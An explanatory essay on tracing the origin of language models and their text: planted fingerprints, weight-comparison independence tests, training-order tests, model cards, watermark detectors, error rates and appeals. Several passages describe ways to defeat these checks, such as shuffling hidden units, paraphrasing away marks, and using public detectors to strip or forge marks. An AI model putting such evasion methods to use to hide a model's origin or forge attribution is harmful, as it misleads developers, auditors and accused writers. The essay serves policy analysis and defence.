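The planned answers are sensible but uncommon. For example, one prompt asks for the official language of Germany, and the planned answer is "Deutsch" rather than "German". Before the fine-tuning, the model gave the planned answers an average probability of 1.4%. Llama 3.1 8B lost little of its score on a standard set of benchmarks, whereas earlier methods did noticeable damage after a few hundred fingerprints. It also retained more of the new fingerprints than of the older kinds after further fine-tuning on a common set of instructions.

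An unrelated model will sometimes give a planned answer by chance. Nasery and colleagues prove a limit on how often this leads to a false accusation:

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

where

- *M* is the number of secret prompts the developer sends;
- *m* is the number of matches it requires; and
- *k* is the number of tokens from which it drew each answer, here three.

A developer that sends 100 fingerprint prompts and requires 60 matching answers would wrongly accuse at most about one unrelated model in 1.5 million. It would still recognize its own model if fine-tuning erased up to 40 of the fingerprints. The limit on false accusations holds only if the developer chose the answers at random and kept them secret.

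A test needs only 100 fingerprints, but planting thousands allows repeated tests. Each test reveals its prompts to the host, and proving the result to others may reveal them to everyone, after which any host can filter them out. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint works only once. At 100 prompts per test, 24,576 fingerprints would last for 245 tests.

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with both of these schemes and found that exact pairs of prompts and answers often stopped working altogether after quantization, pruning or fine-tuning. Sometimes the pairs failed when a host simply added a different system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's message.

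### A watermark in one language

Gloaguen and colleagues instead teach a model to watermark everything it writes within one subject or language, which was French in their main experiments. They distilled a watermark into the model's French and penalised it for departing from the original model when it wrote anything else. To test a service, the developer asks it many questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens.

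The developer can collect as much text as it likes, so even a badly weakened mark is often enough to identify the model. If a key makes half the vocabulary green and fine-tuning has reduced the share of green tokens in the model's French output to 51%, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each still give a *z*-score of about 8.9.

Gloaguen and colleagues planted a fingerprint in three models with between one and eight billion weights, then ran the detector five times in each setting. With 1,000 questions, it recognised the model all five times in all 25 ordinary deployment scenarios and in five deliberate attempts to evade it. Average benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point, though scores on a French test fell by one to three points.

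Only the key holder can run the test, and it works only if the service answers in French. A match also leaves some doubt about how the mark got there. Gu and colleagues taught models a watermark by training them on marked text, so a model trained on the marked model's French answers might test positive without containing any of its weights.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Planted fingerprints don't help with the many models that developers have already released without them, but heritage tests can work on these models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed several such tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* for cases where an investigator has the files of both models being compared.

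Before training begins, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. A test of whether two models share an origin tries to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that they started from separate sets of random numbers. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of finding a match at least as close as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.5 is unremarkable, while one in a million is strong evidence that the models share an origin.

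The tests rely on the arbitrary order of the hidden units in each layer of a model. A layer contains thousands of these small components, each with its own weights, and shuffling them together with their connections would not change the model's output. Two independent models therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their positions.

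The main test has three steps:

1. Pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other, using each unit only once. The investigator can compare either the units' weights or their activations, meaning how strongly they respond to the same text.
2. Calculate the correlation between the positions of the paired units.
3. Convert the correlation into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

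If a layer had only five units, two independent models would line up perfectly once in 120 times. With ten units, it would happen once in about 3.6 million times. Real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 pairs of related models, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could store. Comparisons of Llama 2 7B with four models from other training runs gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88, which are no significant evidence that they were related. The test also identified the mathematical model Llemma as related to Llama 2, although its developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens to make it, equal to 37.5% of the tokens in Llama 2's original training.

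Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, turned out to share its origin with Meta's Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same size and architecture showed no connection.

Comparing models' outputs would have been much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of two unrelated models did.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the main test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In Llama-style models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who reorders one set must reorder the other the same way or the model will stop working properly. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models with different architectures. For example, Zhu and colleagues used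 it to identify which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs looked much like genuine p-values.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models' weights after removing the structure that training produces in any model of a given type. On small models and GPT-2, the resulting score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, including after quantization and pruning. It also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 models, a small sample.

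Anyone can run these tests on open-weight models without asking the developers, which makes them well suited to independent auditors. But the tests can't show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. Release dates will often settle that. A more serious limitation is that an investigator needs the suspected model's weights, which a company like Cursor keeps on its own servers.

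### Testing a model through its answers

For such cases, Kuditipudi and five co-authors use the order of a model's training data. Developers normally shuffle the data, so the order is random, and a model retains what it was trained on late slightly better than what it was trained on early. The investigator measures the probability that the suspected model assigns to each of a sample of training passages. If the later passages tend to be more probable, the model probably descends from the one trained in that order. A model trained on the same data in a different order won't show this trend.

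The trend is very weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a result only one standard deviation above zero, while a million give a result ten standard deviations above zero.

The researchers tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data are public, and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the Pythia derivatives gave much weaker evidence of their origin, but these had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method still worked when a service returned only text, not probabilities.

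The test can still work after heavy further training, but it takes more computation. One version of OLMo had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the period being tested. The p-value was still below 10⁻⁴, but the researchers had to run 256 million tokens through the model to get it. A similar test might have worked on Composer 2, but Moonshot would probably have had to run it, because the test requires knowing the order of Kimi's training data. Kuditipudi and co-authors suggest that developers who won't publish their data could disclose part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check a result.

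It is harder to work from text alone, as an investigator must with a social media account. The researchers tried two approaches:

- **Shared phrases.** The investigator counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, this took 1.28 million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.025. That might be enough to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from one model, but it is useless for a single account.
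- **Retraining.** The developer repeats the last part of the training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the real model. With only 640 tokens from a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001. But in experiments with tiny models, the method failed once someone had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as much data as its original training.

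An investigator without the training data has weaker options. *Stemma* (2026) sorts a model's answers into a fixed set of categories and records which prompts lead to which categories. Related models keep more of the original's resulting map than unrelated models do. The method requires access to the service, but no secret has to be planted in the model.

Identifying a model by its writing style requires even less access to it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to say which of eight models from different families had written a text. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After another model had paraphrased the texts and the researchers had removed all formatting and punctuation, it was still right 56% of the time. It did much worse within one family, choosing correctly between two Llama models 61%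 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This kind of classifier always picks one of its candidate models, even if none of them generated the text. It is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but I wouldn't accuse a company based on its output.

### What model cards record

The easiest way to learn a model's origin is to read its model card, its documentation page on a hosting platform. The card may name the base model, but the uploader doesn't have to fill this in, and no mechanism exists to check the entry, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out. A company that offers its model only as a service might not publish a card.

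Gaps in a model's recorded lineage matter more when the model has been modified many times. A licence condition on the original can apply to a derivative several generations later, so someone checking compliance needs the full lineage. Security researchers need it too, because prompts that bypass a base model's safeguards tend to work on its descendants.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 85% stated a licence. But the cards varied widely in how much they covered, and popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

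Chae and colleagues describe two ways in which a record of a model's ancestry can fail. First, documentation gets lost or goes out of date as people modify models and release them again, so a derivative may no longer carry the original's warnings. Second, other influences often don't get recorded at all. A developer may train its model on text generated by another model, or use another model to grade its answers, and model cards rarely report this in any standard way. They call this the "hidden heritage problem". A downstream developer then can't tell whether a model's refusal of certain requests came from its own developer or from somebody else's system.

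The survey is only indirect evidence for this, since it counted safety terms, use policies and licences, not the share of cards that leave out a parent model.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard card for each model that lists its parent models, sources of synthetic data, distillation and feedback from other models. They suggest that platforms could pass this information on automatically when someone publishes a derivative, and that developers could sign their cards cryptographically. A signature would show who wrote a card and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was true. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to report selectively, and recommend outside audits and checks by the platforms.

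Heritage tests could provide some of these checks, and they can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Researchers often use a Pythia model whose documentation says that its training data contained no duplicates. Kuditipudi and co-authors tested the model and found very strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it had been trained on the version of the data with duplicates.

Proof of training is a more ambitious idea, in which a developer uses cryptography to prove that it trained a model in a certain way without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that this still takes far too much computation for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of pieces of data.

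### Merged and distilled models

A model can have more than one origin. If someone merges a German version of Llama 3.1 8B with a mathematical one, an independence test should link the result to both parents, but also to every other derivative of Llama 3.1 8B, since all of them started from the same random initial weights. Casper and colleagues list handling merged models and measuring how much each parent contributed among the main gaps in current methods.

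Distillation is a different problem, because the new model may contain none of the old one's weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if one learned everything from the other's answers. Thakur and Khoury also designed their test to separate distilled models from true descendants. Excluding distilled models makes sense when checking whether a company copied a set of files, but it doesn't help trace where a model got its abilities.

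DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training Qwen and Llama models further. *TokenPrint* (2026), a provenance study, puts them in groups of their own because they belong fully to neither the original model's line nor DeepSeek's. A comparison of weights would trace one of these models to Alibaba or Meta, although much of what users value in it may come from DeepSeek.

Tests that use a model's answers might do better. Casper and colleagues think the training-order method could work across architectures, including on distilled models, but the published experiments cover only models that inherited weights. Style is an unreliable guide to origin. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers, and a classifier told them apart between 75% and more than 99% of the time, so a distilled model can evidently write quite differently from its teacher. Kuditipudi and co-authors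 also found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

Comparing weights couldn't have settled whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, even if Anthropic had published Fable's weights. Anthropic's records of who sent requests to Fable, and how many they sent, would probably be better evidence.

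## Who can run the detector, and how far its verdict can be trusted

A company's records of who used its hosted model are hard for outsiders to check, because the company holds them. Most watermarks have the same weakness, because the detector needs a secret key. Only the key holder can test a text, and everyone else has to trust the result it reports.

### What the key holder controls

A key holder can refuse to test a text, or test it and misreport the result. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) considers providers that deliberately certify texts their models never wrote. It also describes a "ghostwriting mode", in which a company supplies text without the usual mark even where marking is mandatory. The company could still recognise this text with a second secret key.

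Problems remain even if the key holder is honest. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) points out that someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to the company that runs the detector. The result is also hard to challenge. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that nobody can independently confirm a provider's result, and that neither writers nor readers can see whether a text carries a mark.

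Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to guard the detector. If a developer gave a court's expert the detector for GaussMark, OpenStamp or the mark by Christ and colleagues, the expert could also use it to make an unmarked copy of the model.

### What a public detector gives away

A public detector lets anyone check a text for the mark without having to trust the developer. The usual objection is that people could use it to keep editing a text until the mark disappears, or until a mark appears in a text the model never wrote. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector would help such people, testing four versions of two common watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

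Even without a detector, paraphrasing removed the mark from 70–95% of texts, depending on the watermark. Access to a yes-or-no detector raised this to 81–99% and let people stop paraphrasing sooner, which kept the wording closer to the original. Forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less with a yes-or-no detector, but up to 79% of the time with one that showed a score for each token. A detector that gave a single p-value for the whole text revealed nearly as much as the token scores.

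These results suggest that offering a yes-or-no detector harms a hosted provider less than researchers usually assume. They are weaker evidence about open weights, because the watermarks were in the sampler rather than the weights. Someone altering a marked model could use a public detector to check whether they had changed the weights enough to evade detection, and a single success would apply to everything the altered model writes.

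Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the developer uses two keys and publishes one. Software picks a key at random for each token, so each key can detect about half the mark. The public tests a text with the published key, while the developer tests it with both. In an untouched text, the two halves of the mark should be about equally strong. If someone has used the public detector to add or remove the mark, the public half will have changed more than the private half, and the developer can run a second test for this imbalance.

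The second test caught most forgeries by people who didn't know about it. Other forgers knew about it and kept the imbalance small. In the worst case, where the public detector showed a score for each token, these forgers fooled that detector almost every time. About 45% of their forgeries also passed both private tests, so the developer would misjudge them, which is a serious problem if someone has to answer for the text.

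### Arrangements in between

Researchers have proposed several other ways to share detection without publishing the whole key.

| Arrangement | Who can test a text | What users have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Query service | Anyone the key holder admits | The service answers honestly and stays open |
| Query service with proofs | Anyone the key holder admits | The developer committed to the right key in advance |
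| Trusted third party | The third party, or anyone it admits | It keeps the keys safe, and developers really mark their text |
| Several holders | Each named holder | No holder leaks its key |
| Digital signature | Anyone | The signing key stays secret, and enough of the text survives |

An ordinary query service requires the most trust, since the user sends in a text and gets back an answer. *VOW* (2026) describes a service that can neither read the text nor lie about the result:

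1. The provider publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one version of the detector.
2. The person testing a text scrambles each token together with the tokens before it, and sends these to the service.
3. The service applies the key to the scrambled tokens and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
4. The tester unscrambles the results, counts the green tokens and works out the verdict.

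Anyone who later has the text and the record of the exchange can repeat the calculation without the key or the provider's help, though the service can still refuse to answer. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A key holder can therefore prove that it ran the detector correctly without disclosing the key. Neither method prevents honest errors. If an unmarked text happens to contain too many green tokens, the result will be misleading, and the proof will confirm only that the detector calculated it correctly.

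*VOW* also assumes that only the provider's own system uses the key to generate text. Marked weights would break this assumption, because anyone who downloads them can produce marked text. A match could then show which model produced the text, but not which service ran it.

A trusted third party can run the detector, using keys that developers hand over or keys that it issues to them. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* favors having the third party issue the keys, because a provider can't falsely claim a text if somebody else controls the test. A single third party could also check for many providers' marks at once, but it couldn't stop a provider from leaving the mark out. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a third party that tests for marks without having any provider's key, partly so that courts and regulators could use the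 results.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a central verifier with a public website. The verifier would first check for signed information attached to the file, then send the text to each participating provider's detector. People would not have to guess which company to ask. But the providers would run their own detectors, so the verifier would have to rely on the results they report.

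In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) points out that if a hundred companies host the same open-weight DeepSeek model and each adds its own watermark, a reader may have to ask a hundred services about a single post. A mark in the weights would largely avoid this problem, since every host that ran the original files would produce text with the same mark. The developer would then hold the watermark key for text generated on other companies' servers.

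*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) proposes a watermark that several named organisations can each detect with their own key. If the text is long enough and nobody has compromised the keys, they should all reach the same verdict. A developer, a university and a regulator could each run the test, and the others could easily expose a false report by one of them.

The most ambitious designs use digital signatures. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create a new one. *DHMark* (2026) calls this public verifiability, to distinguish it from public detection, in which anyone can look for the mark but may also be able to forge it. A valid signature shows only that the text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the whole document came from the issuer.

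Signatures in text are fragile. Milis and colleagues note that one design works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and that another is impractical for predictable text. They conclude that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable all at once. Signatures have a more basic problem with open weights, because the released model can sign its text only if the published files let it, and then everyone who downloads those files can sign text too.

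### How OpenAI and Anthropic share their detectors

No major developer of open-weight models runs a well-documented public detection service, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that host closed models. Several of these companies began marking text in 2026 because of new EU rules.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI had built another text watermark and a detector years earlier but did not release them. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the company considered that mark trivial to evade and worried about unfairness to people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

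OpenAI gives access to the detector only to researchers and expert organisations it approves case by case (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The detector reports only whether it finds a mark, and gives no information about the user or the conversation. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of missed marks and false positives, although its tools for checking images and audio are public. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

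Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide with a version of Google's SynthID-Text. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026), it promised a detection service soon. That service is now in private preview, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups may apply, as may some businesses that have to check their own output. Individual writers are not listed. A university could therefore have access to the detector while a student it accuses does not.

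Byrne's (2026) *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an influential text watermark in 2022, is "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detection tools. Access may widen under the EU's voluntary code, which sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making detectors work together, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*.

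These companies have two advantages that a developer of an open-weight model would lack. They can replace a key that leaks or proves faulty, whereas the mark in released weights stays the same in every copy. They can also shut down their models when they shut down their detectors. People may keep using released weights long after the developer has lost interest in testing texts or gone out of business, which is a good argument for depositing the key with somebody else.

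### An advertised error rate is an average

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that for many watermarks, the stated rate is only an average over all the keys the developer might have chosen. Suppose that 90% of possible keys never flag a human text and the other 10% flag one human text in ten. The average rate is 1%, but a developer uses a single key, and if it came from the second group, the detector's actual rate would be 10%.

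Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks and tested each key on 10,000 unmarked texts from each dataset. They counted a key as bad if it wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of a dataset's texts, when the target was 1%. The table gives the share of bad keys on the worst dataset and the share of marked 1,000-token texts that the detector caught at the usual threshold and at a much stricter one.

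| Watermark | Bad keys | Caught, usual threshold | Caught, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 14.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GaussMark | 17.1% | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| textGrain, as rebuilt by Dao and colleagues | 4.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Some keys produce too many false positives because human texts share many of the same word pairs. If a green list happens to include several very common pairs, the detector will count too many green tokens in almost everything people write. The usual calculation for GaussMark gives a false positive rate of exactly 1%, but that is also an average over keys.

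Making the green list depend on more of the preceding tokens reduces the problem, because any particular sequence of four tokens is rare. This removed the bad keys on ordinary web text, though not on computer code. But Gu and colleagues found that models have trouble learning such lists, so the green lists that are easiest to put into weights are also the most likely to have bad keys.

Some detectors set their threshold by running the key on a sample of human texts. This works well for texts similar to the sample but can fail badly for others. Dao and colleagues calibrated a published SynthID detector on web pages and found no bad keys on other pages from the same source. On Python code, every key was bad, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked files. The calibration was also less accurate on newer texts. They suspect that Google uses this version of the detector but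 couldn't confirm it.

The strict threshold in the table guarantees a low false positive rate for most keys. If the average false positive rate over all keys is *a* × *b*, then at most a share *b* of the keys can have a rate above *a*, since otherwise the average would be higher. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a developer can set both *a* and *b* to 0.5% and run the detector at a false positive rate of 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. At that setting, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys in any dataset. The stricter threshold reduces detection more for short texts, because they contain less evidence. The method doesn't work for the calibrated SynthID detector, which has no theoretical error rate to start from.

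A developer that plans to release weights could test a green-list key on many kinds of human writing before training the model to use it. The test requires only the key and the tokenizer, and it is worth doing because the developer can't replace a bad key after release.

### How many flags are correct

The probability that a flagged text carries the mark depends partly on how common marked texts are, so even an accurate false positive rate isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose a platform tests one million texts, of which 2%, or 20,000, carry the mark. Its detector catches 70% of marked texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

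- It correctly flags 70% of 20,000 texts, which is 14,000.
- It wrongly flags 5% of 980,000 texts, which is 49,000.

Of the 63,000 flags, only 14,000, or 22%, are correct. If the platform punished everyone whose text the detector flagged, it would punish more than three people wrongly for each one it punished rightly. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where

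- *π* is the share of texts that carry the mark;
- *t* is the true positive rate; and
- *f* is the false positive rate.

Reducing the false positive rate helps most. At 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 9,800 texts, and 59% of its flags would be correct. At 0.1%, 93% would be correct. Catching every marked text while leaving the false positive rate at 5% would raise the share of correct flags only from 22% to 29%. Fine-tuning lowers that share, because it weakens the mark without reducing false positives. If the detector caught only 40% of marked texts, as in the earlier example of a fine-tuned model, 14% of its flags would be correct at the 5% false positive rate.

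The same detector is much more useful when there is already a good reason for suspicion. If other evidence puts the chance that a text carries the mark at 50%, a flag raises it to 93%, even with a 5% false positive rate. But that evidence has to be independent of the detector, so a teacher who suspects an essay only because the detector flagged it is still in the first situation.

Flags on several texts by the same person may not be independent evidence. If a key reacts to phrases that the writer uses often, the detector could wrongly flag their work repeatedly.

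### Missing marks and forged marks

The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. In the example, the detector would miss 6,000 of the marked texts. Suppose also that 300,000 of the unmarked texts came from other models. The detector would flag only 15,000 of these, so about 31% of the unflagged texts would be machine-written.

Anthropic says its own models' text may carry no detectable mark if it is too short, comes from an older model, or has been edited or translated. If a model's weights have been released, a downstream developer may also have weakened the mark by fine-tuning. A writer therefore can't use a negative result to prove they didn't use a model, and an institution that treats unmarked work as human-written will mostly reward people who know which models to use.

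A mark can also remain in a text that someone has edited since the model wrote it. Puccetti warns that this lets people attribute malicious content to a provider, and Milis and colleagues give the example of inserting a person's name into a defamatory sentence. Puccetti also finds that marks that survive editing are open to this abuse, while marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove.

Forgery matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone can use the model to write harmful text with a genuine mark. But the developer may still get the blame. If a newspaper reports that a threatening letter "carried the company's watermark", readers may think the letter came from the company's own service. A developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights could reduce this confusion by using a different key for each version. If a letter matched only the released version's key, the developer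 could point out that it had no control over that copy. But outsiders would have to trust the developer about which key matched, unless someone else could check.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* argues that signatures would let a provider refute a false accusation, because it wouldn't be responsible for text without its signature. That defence is reasonable for a service that signs everything it generates, but it fails if people can remove the signature or if the provider has a ghostwriting mode that leaves text unsigned.

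### What an accused writer would need

Even a correct match may not show that a writer did anything wrong. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) objects that Anthropic's mark can flag text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic replies that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, so light corrections may leave too little to detect. But it concedes that a match can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) warns about employers, publishers and recruiters who treat a match as proof of cheating, since a mark can't show who did the thinking.

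The evidence needed depends on what will happen to the writer. A commenter on *Is text watermarking a lost cause?* observes that a court case, a threatening letter and an internal rule require different standards of proof. A platform might reasonably use a flag to decide which posts a moderator should read first. Dao and colleagues urge caution wherever a false positive would do serious harm, so a university that expelled a student on a flag alone would be ignoring their advice.

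A fair appeal would give the writer at least the following:

1. The exact text that the accuser tested, because a detector can give a different answer for an extract.
2. The detector's version, score and threshold.
3. The false positive rate of the actual key on similar writing, including texts of the same length, subject and language.
4. The number of other texts that the accuser tested, which determines how many false flags to expect.
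5. A second test by someone who doesn't work for the developer or the accuser.
6. A chance to show drafts and notes, and to explain any permitted use of AI.

The second item conflicts with the security of the mark, since detailed scores make forgery practical. An independent expert could see the scores in confidence, or the parties could use a system like *VOW*, which lets a reviewer check the result without the key. OpenAI's detector gives approved users only a yes or no, which protects the mark but leaves an accused writer with little to challenge.

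An auditor without the key can estimate a detector's false positive rate by submitting texts known to be written by people and counting how many it flags. The texts should include the kinds of writing that people might be accused of generating with a model, and the key holder shouldn't know which texts belong to the audit. If the detector flags none of 300 such texts, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate for that kind of writing is below 1%. Confirming the 0.0025% rate this way would take about 120,000 texts.

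## Who gains from lasting marks, and whether they reach misuse

A developer that marks its weights uses extra computing time and usually loses some model quality, while many of the people who might benefit work elsewhere. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. This probably applies to marks, except where they help a developer enforce its licence.

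### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Gloaguen and colleagues say the main reason to fingerprint a model is to enforce restrictive licences. A fingerprint could also help the developer learn how people use or misuse the model.

The loss of quality can be uneven. The French-language fingerprint that Gloaguen and colleagues tested had almost no effect on average scores, but on a coding test the smallest model's score fell from 37% to 31% and the largest model's from 66% to 63%. A third model's score did not fall, so chance may explain part of the difference.

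They detected the fingerprint reliably in the laboratory, but note that no precedent has established whether such licences are enforceable. A fingerprint is also less useful to a developer that uses a permissive licence, because the licence has few terms to enforce.

Developers of closed models would also like proof of descent. In June 2026, researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios treated the claim as unproven, and Z.AI did not respond to its request for comment. A reliable test could have helped the closed models' developers prove the claim if it was true, or helped Z.AI disprove it if it was false.

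A downstream developer could use a mark to check what a supplier says about a model's origin. This matters when the original model has a fault. Tse and colleagues point out that biases and vulnerabilities in a popular base model spread to the applications built on it, and that a corrected version helps only those who adopt it. A developer who knew which base model they had would know which warnings applied, but not whether somebody had added a fault later.

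A company that builds on a marked model would have another company's mark in its own product, which could expose it to a licence claim. An honest company that already knows its base model and names it publicly gains very little from the mark.

### Platforms, researchers and regulators

A hosting platform could use marks to recognise new copies of a model it has removed. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of new models may arrive in a day. But the platform has the files, so it can compare their weights with those of the removed model even without a mark. Marks would help mainly if checking them took less work than comparing weights, or if they survived tricks that defeat the comparison. The platform would also have to investigate a match before deleting it, because most descendants of a misused model are probably harmless.

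Researchers who measure how widely a model is used might gain more, since they don't have to decide whether the model wrote any single text. Suppose that a key makes half the vocabulary green and that text from fine-tuned copies of the marked model is 54% green. In a million tokens of posts from a social media platform, a researcher finds that 50.5% are green. The excess over 50% is an eighth of what it would be if these copies had written everything, so they wrote about 12.5% of the text, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

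But the estimate depends heavily on the key. If people's own writing is also 50.5% green under that key, the true share is zero. The researcher should check the key on posts from before the model's release. Both the estimate and this check require the key holder's cooperation.

A regulator could use marks to find out which model was involved in an incident, or to check that developers obey a rule on marking. Either use would require publicly funded testing that doesn't rely on the developer's word. The experiments on marks measure how often a detector finds them, but a regulator would need evidence of how often a match changed the outcome of an investigation.

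### Victims and ordinary users

Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message, or finds a fake sexual image of themselves online, usually wants the content removed and the person responsible found. A mark identifies only the model, so the police would still need other evidence, such as a hosting company's records. Marks don't harm victims directly, but they could do so indirectly if a platform took a missing mark as a sign that a fake image was real.

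Ordinary users might like to recognise other people's machine-written text, but marks would make their own recognisable too. Many of them run open models for privacy, which the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists among the benefits of open weights. A mark shared by every copy of a model doesn't remove this benefit.

### Marks unique to each download

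Casper and colleagues distinguish watermarks that identify a model from those that identify a single copy of it. A platform could create the second kind by putting a different key in each copy and recording who downloaded it. A match could then be traced to the account that downloaded that copy.

This is much harder to do reliably, because the investigator has to test each text against every key. People download gpt-oss-120b about three million times a month. With that many keys and a false positive rate of one in a million for each, an unmarked text would match about three keys by accident. To keep the chance of any accidental match below 1%, the rate for each key has to be about one in 300 million, which means a *z* of about 5.8.

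The investigator therefore needs longer texts. If half the vocabulary is green and the marked model's text is 60% green, an average text reaches a *z* of 5.8 at about 840 tokens. With a single key and a 1% false positive rate, about 135 tokens are enough. If fine-tuning has reduced the green share to 54%, these lengths rise to about 5,300 and 850 tokens.

Even a correct match identifies only the person who downloaded the copy. People pass files on, and a company may download one copy for thousands of employees. Misusers could also obtain several copies and compare them to locate the marks, or average them to weaken each mark.

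The platform would have to identify everyone who downloads a model and prevent redistribution, which would remove much of the point of an open release. It would also hold a list linking names to keys, which a thief could steal or a government could demand to find the author of a pseudonymous article. Marks of this kind make more sense when a developer restricts downloads to vetted researchers, because the developer already knows who has each copy and the mark could help it trace a leak.

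A shared mark protects privacy well only if many people use the model. If a version for a small language has its own mark and only twenty people have downloaded it, a match narrows the source to those twenty people. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern about identifiers for AI agents. An identifier may reveal nothing about a user by itself, but outsiders could work out who the user was if an incident report also gave times and details of what the agent did.

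### What people have learned about misuse without marks

Some of the clearest evidence of misuse concerns images. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. They also cite studies that name the models people commonly use for deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion 1.x, FLUX and HunyuanVideo. None of these models' documentation mentions a provenance method, so the researchers behind those studies apparently identified the models in other ways.

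Misused text models can be easy to find as well. To show how many models have had their refusals removed, Casper and colleagues link to Hugging Face searches for "uncensored" and "abliterated", a common label for such models. Uploaders choose these names so that people can find the files. But the number of these models is a poor measure of harm, since people also use them for fiction and security work. Casper and colleagues also mention variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which are stronger evidence of bad intent.

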